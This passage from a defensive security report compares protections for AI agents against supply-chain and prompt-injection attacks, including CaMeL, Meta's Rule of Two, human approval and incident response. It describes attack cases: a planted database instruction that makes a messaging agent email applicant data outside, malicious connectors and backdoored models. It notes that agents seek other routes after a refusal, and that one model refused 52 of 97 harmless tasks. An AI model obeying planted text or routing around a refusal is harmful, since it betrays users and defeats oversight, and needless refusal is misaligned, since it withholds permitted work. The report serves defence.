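Eric Paulsen of Coder told Help Net Security that build credentials should expire within an hour. A thief who copied a one-hour credential five minutes after it was issued would have 55 minutes to use it, and the durabletask attacker needed only 35 minutes to upload three malicious versions. Expiry is therefore better at preventing resale and later reuse than immediate misuse. It also does little if the malicious code can request a new token, as the agent-framework malware tried to do, so the company has to restrict what the job may request.

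The company can also block connections to any address that isn't on an approved list. The agent-framework malware sent everything it collected in one request to webhook.site, a public service that few build jobs need, so a list would probably have stopped the upload. The list has to be enforced outside the sandbox, where the hook can't edit it. It would not stop uploads to an approved code host, which the LiteLLM malware used as its fallback.

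Finally, the company can delete the machine after each job. This removes leftover malware, such as the LiteLLM backdoor or the program that monitored stolen tokens. Deletion doesn't undo a theft, and anything the job saved to a cache or built into a release survives. It also destroys the evidence unless the machine has already sent its logs elsewhere.

Paulsen says that with these limits and an internal mirror of approved packages, a compromised package has "very little to steal and nowhere to send it". That seems right for the cloud key and the database login, but the package could still steal the project's source code and send data out through the code host.

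### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Removing secrets is not an option when the agent needs them for its work. An email assistant has to read the mailbox, and anyone can put text in it by sending a message. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties that are dangerous together:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
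- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision. An email assistant could drop A by reading only messages from trusted senders, B by working in a test environment without real data, or C by sending messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

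A coding assistant can easily read a stranger's documentation, have access to company code and use the internet, all at once. In Meta's example of an internal coding agent, the company keeps out untrusted text by filtering everything the agent reads according to who wrote it. But if an attacker took over a trusted author's account, the attacker's text would pass the filter.

Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web first and then lose its outside connection before opening internal systems. Cutting the connection would prevent a leak, but any planted text the agent had read online would still be in its context and could lead it to sabotage internal records if it had permission to edit them.

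Meta's examples are hypothetical, and it reports no test results for the rule. It also says that the rule does not cover excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes, and that a design can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

### How CaMeL separates plans from data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, lets an agent use untrusted text without letting that text add steps to the task. It divides the work between two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a supplier's invoice in the mailbox and send the total to the accounts department.

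1. A privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the mailbox. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the total and sends it to accounts.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the total.
3. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the company's policies before each tool call. A policy might forbid sending private data to someone who isn't authorised to read it.

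If the invoice contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the program doesn't change, because the model that wrote the program never saw the instruction. An instruction in the invoice could still make the quarantined model return a false total, which the program would then send to accounts. CaMeL is therefore better at preventing unauthorised actions than false records.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that each CaMeL policy checks one tool call at a time, which makes it hard to express a rule about a whole run, such as a requirement that the agent eventually delete every temporary copy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that CaMeL can also miss information that leaks through a condition. Suppose a program sets a flag to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a private message mentions a merger. If the flag stays at "no", CaMeL doesn't mark it as private, even though it reveals that the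 message doesn't mention a merger. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that it prevents such leaks. A related design, FIDES, has one, but only for an agent with a fixed control structure.

#### Results with several agents

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) finds that protecting each agent separately is not enough when agents give one another tasks. The researchers planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of the applicants over Slack. One agent read the database, and the coordinator inserted the result into its request to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also followed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

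The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. They tested it on MultiAgentDojo, their multi-agent version of the AgentDojo benchmark, with 949 attacks per model and configuration. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
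| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The average without CaMeL is 12.9%, but almost all of that comes from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the test can't show whether CaMeL protects it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune, since attacks succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition. They also ran CaMeL without any security policies, so the results measure only its protection against added steps.

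On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85, a total of about 14 tasks in every 100. Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to write its program before seeing any data, so the agent could not add a step when a result showed that the task needed one. This probably makes CaMeL a poor fit for repairing code, where each test result determines what to try next.

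Fable 5's score on MultiAgentDojo is harder to interpret. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that it completed 69.1% of harmless tasks without CaMeL, but also that it refused 52 of the 97. If refusals count as failures, it could have completed at most 46.4%. The refusals may come from a different configuration.

According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), some attacks in the original AgentDojo overwrite information the agent needs, such as the details of a bill it has to pay, so the agent can't complete the task whatever defence is used. Peters-Gill and colleagues counted lost tasks in runs without attacks, which avoids this problem.

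### What these designs assume about tools and models

The CaMeL results provide little evidence about malicious tools, because CaMeL trusts tool descriptions and does not control the code behind them. With the malicious postmark-mcp connector, the privileged model would have written a correct program and the policy would have approved the recipient, but the connector would still have sent the attacker a copy of the email. The Rule of Two has the same weakness, because a malicious package on the same machine can send messages even when the agent cannot.

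*MalTool* (Hu, Jia et al., 2026) explains that a tool normally receives the user's request only if the agent passes it on, but can read the agent's files, which often include the agent's memory. Running each connector in its own sandbox, with only the files and addresses it needs, would reduce this access. Sandboxing would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because it needed to handle the emails it copied.

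Another defence, *TRUSTDESC* (2026), generates a tool's description from its code so that the developer can't mislead the model. It doesn't address malicious code, on the grounds that existing scanners can identify it before installation. In the MalTool tests, however, scanners missed malicious code and also flagged many harmless tools.

CaMeL also assumes that the privileged model has not been compromised. If that model has a backdoor and the user's request contains the trigger, the model could write a malicious program. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents a design that treats the main model as a possible attacker. The model has to write its actions in Scala, and the compiler rejects code that could send classified data to an unauthorised destination. The design still relies on the compiler, its own library and the system that runs the code, so a malicious package in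 any of them would be trusted too.

### When human approval helps

Approval works best for rare, serious actions that the request describes completely, such as paying a new supplier or deleting a database. The approver can look up the supplier's account number or ask a colleague whether anyone still uses the database. Approval works badly for frequent small commands and for commands that start code the approver can't see.

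When a tool asks for approval to install a package, the prompt shows a name and perhaps a version, but not the installation script or the other packages that come with it. Even a local command can hide what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking setup command, where approving the command authorises whatever code is in the setup script. Of the 290 reports about agents and files in that study, 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information, and 80 involved users who had allowed all actions without prompts.

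#### Approval fatigue

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate could reflect carelessness, but careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands is stronger evidence of carelessness. According to Hyrax, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

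Anthropic was testing its own product, and the classifier still let 116 dangerous commands through. The testers and the classifier both judged commands, so the results don't show how well either would detect a harmless-looking installation that runs hidden code.

Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual prompts by reflex. However, users also reject plans because they want a different solution, so the figure doesn't show that they notice dangerous ones.

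Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review when under pressure. A tool that treats repeated approvals as a sign of trust may therefore give an agent more freedom because its user is tired. The study suggests having prompts show whether an action can be undone. It also notes that agents look for another way to reach their goal after a refusal, so refusing one command doesn't necessarily prevent the outcome.

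*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) describes a trade-off between fatigue and security. Permanently allowing a command saves effort but gradually widens what the agent can do without asking permission. According to the paper, risk-based screening is the only approach that is claimed to avoid this trade-off, and no product had adopted it. Claude Code's auto mode seems to be a counterexample.

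*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt Claude Code more often. Interrupting can stop an agent that is slowly going wrong, but it is too slow to stop a hook that steals a key within seconds.

### Detection and recovery

To investigate the build job, the company needs the agent's saved conversation and records of the programs that started, the addresses they contacted and the tokens the cloud service issued. These records should go to a separate system as the job runs, because malicious code could alter any logs it can reach. Salesforce's own logs survived the Drift theft.

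Once the company finds the malicious package, the order of its response matters:

1. Disconnect the machine before revoking anything, in case the malware reacts to a revoked token, and save the evidence.
2. Stop the job from obtaining new tokens by removing its permissions in the cloud service.
3. Cancel active sessions and already issued tokens where the service allows it.
4. Replace every secret the job could reach, from a clean machine, and test that the old ones no longer work.
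5. Rebuild the machine from a clean image and clear the caches and mirrors that might reinstall the package.
6. Check what the stolen credentials did elsewhere, including new releases, accounts and changes to code.

Some tokens can't be cancelled early, so the company has to remove the permissions behind them or wait for them to expire. This is another reason to keep token lifetimes short.

The stolen credentials must not give access to the company's backups, or the attacker could delete those too. The company also needs to practise restoring the backups, since a backup job can run every night without producing a usable copy. If the attacker falsifies records, the company needs a backup from before the change. A company that keeps backups for 30 days has no clean copy of a record changed 40 days ago.

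#### Reporting under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Companies that sell software in the EU may also have to report the attack. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting their products' security. Reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month of the fuller notification.

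The Act's definition of a severe incident includes one that has introduced, or could introduce, malicious code into a product, which covers most malicious releases of a commercial AI tool. Volunteers who publish free software outside commercial activity don't have this duty, and organisations that support open-source projects have a narrower one. The manufacturer also has to inform affected users, but the Act doesn't set a deadline in hours for this.

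A warning after 24 hours would have come too late to stop people from installing the malicious LiteLLM versions, but if the authorities had passed it on, it could still have helped victims replace their secrets sooner.

### The May 2026 guidance on agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May. The guidance groups the risks of agents into five categories: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

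One of its scenarios closely matches a supply-chain compromise. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker gains that access by compromising a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because the actions appear under the agent's trusted identity.

The agencies' recommendations include the following:

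- Give each agent its own identity, the least access it needs and credentials that expire when the job ends.
- Check authorisation at every request, not only when the agent starts.
- Separate high-risk agents from other systems, and prevent agents from changing their logs.
- Allow only approved tools and versions, and automatically restrict an agent that behaves unexpectedly.
- Have designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval.
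- Keep a way to return to a version that worked safely.

The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Running a coding assistant on a machine with publishing credentials would not meet that standard. Removing the credentials would help, but the source code may still be sensitive.

The guidance doesn't rank its measures or give evidence of how well they work, and it doesn't discuss approval fatigue. Following its advice to keep components up to date and get them from trusted sources would not have kept out the malicious agent-framework releases, which were new versions of an official Microsoft package. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) followed up with advice that again included live monitoring, logs and a way to halt agents.

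### How the measures compare

In the table, "measured" means an experiment produced a rate, "inferred" means the judgment is based on how a documented incident unfolded, and "untested" means it is based only on reasoning. None of the measured results concerns a malicious package or a tampered model.

| Measure | Malicious package | Malicious skill | Tampered model | Compromised connected account |
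|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Protects files outside the sandbox (inferred, LiteLLM) | Mixed results with Claude Code's restrictions (measured) | Limits what its commands can reach (untested) | No effect on a thief working elsewhere (inferred, Drift) |
| Least privilege | Leaves fewer secrets to steal (inferred, LiteLLM) | Can block some planted actions (inferred, ambient-code) | Leaves fewer secrets and tools to misuse (untested) | Limits which records a stolen token opens (inferred, Drift) |
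| Short-lived credentials | Shorten misuse unless the code can request more (inferred, agent-framework) | Shorten misuse (untested) | Shorten misuse, but the model can leak new ones (untested) | Could have shortened a ten-day theft (inferred, Drift) |
| Approved destinations | Block unknown servers but not an approved code host (inferred, LiteLLM) | Block unknown servers but not approved connectors (untested) | Block unknown servers but not approved connectors (untested) | No effect on a thief working elsewhere (inferred, Drift) |
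| Disposable machines | Remove leftover malware (inferred, LiteLLM) | Remove local changes until the skill returns (untested) | No lasting effect if the same model loads again (untested) | No effect on a stolen token (inferred, Drift) |
| CaMeL | No control over the package's code (untested) | Depends on whether the agent treats the skill as trusted (untested) | Fails if the tampered model writes the program (untested) | Stops text planted in the account's data from adding steps (measured) |
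| Rule of Two | No control over code outside the agent's limits (untested) | Limits the harm if something outside the model enforces it (untested) | Limits the harm if something outside the model enforces it (untested) | No effect on a stolen token (inferred, Drift) |
| Human approval | Weak, because prompts don't show hidden code (inferred, user reports) | Weak for commands, with 13.6% of dangerous ones caught (measured) | Probably weak for the same reason (untested) | No effect, because the thief needs no approval (inferred, Drift) |
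| Separate logs | Can show what ran and where it connected (untested) | Can show which instruction the agent followed (untested) | May show the action but not the backdoor (untested) | Show what the thief did (inferred, Drift) |
| Revoking secrets and issued tokens | Stops further misuse only if complete (inferred, Cline) | Stops further misuse of leaked secrets (untested) | Stops misuse until the model leaks more (untested) | Ends the thief's access through those tokens (inferred, Drift) |
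| Tested backups | Restore damaged data but not secrecy (inferred, Trigger.dev) | Restore damaged data but not secrecy (untested) | Restore damaged data but not secrecy (untested) | Restore damaged data but not secrecy (inferred, Trigger.dev) |
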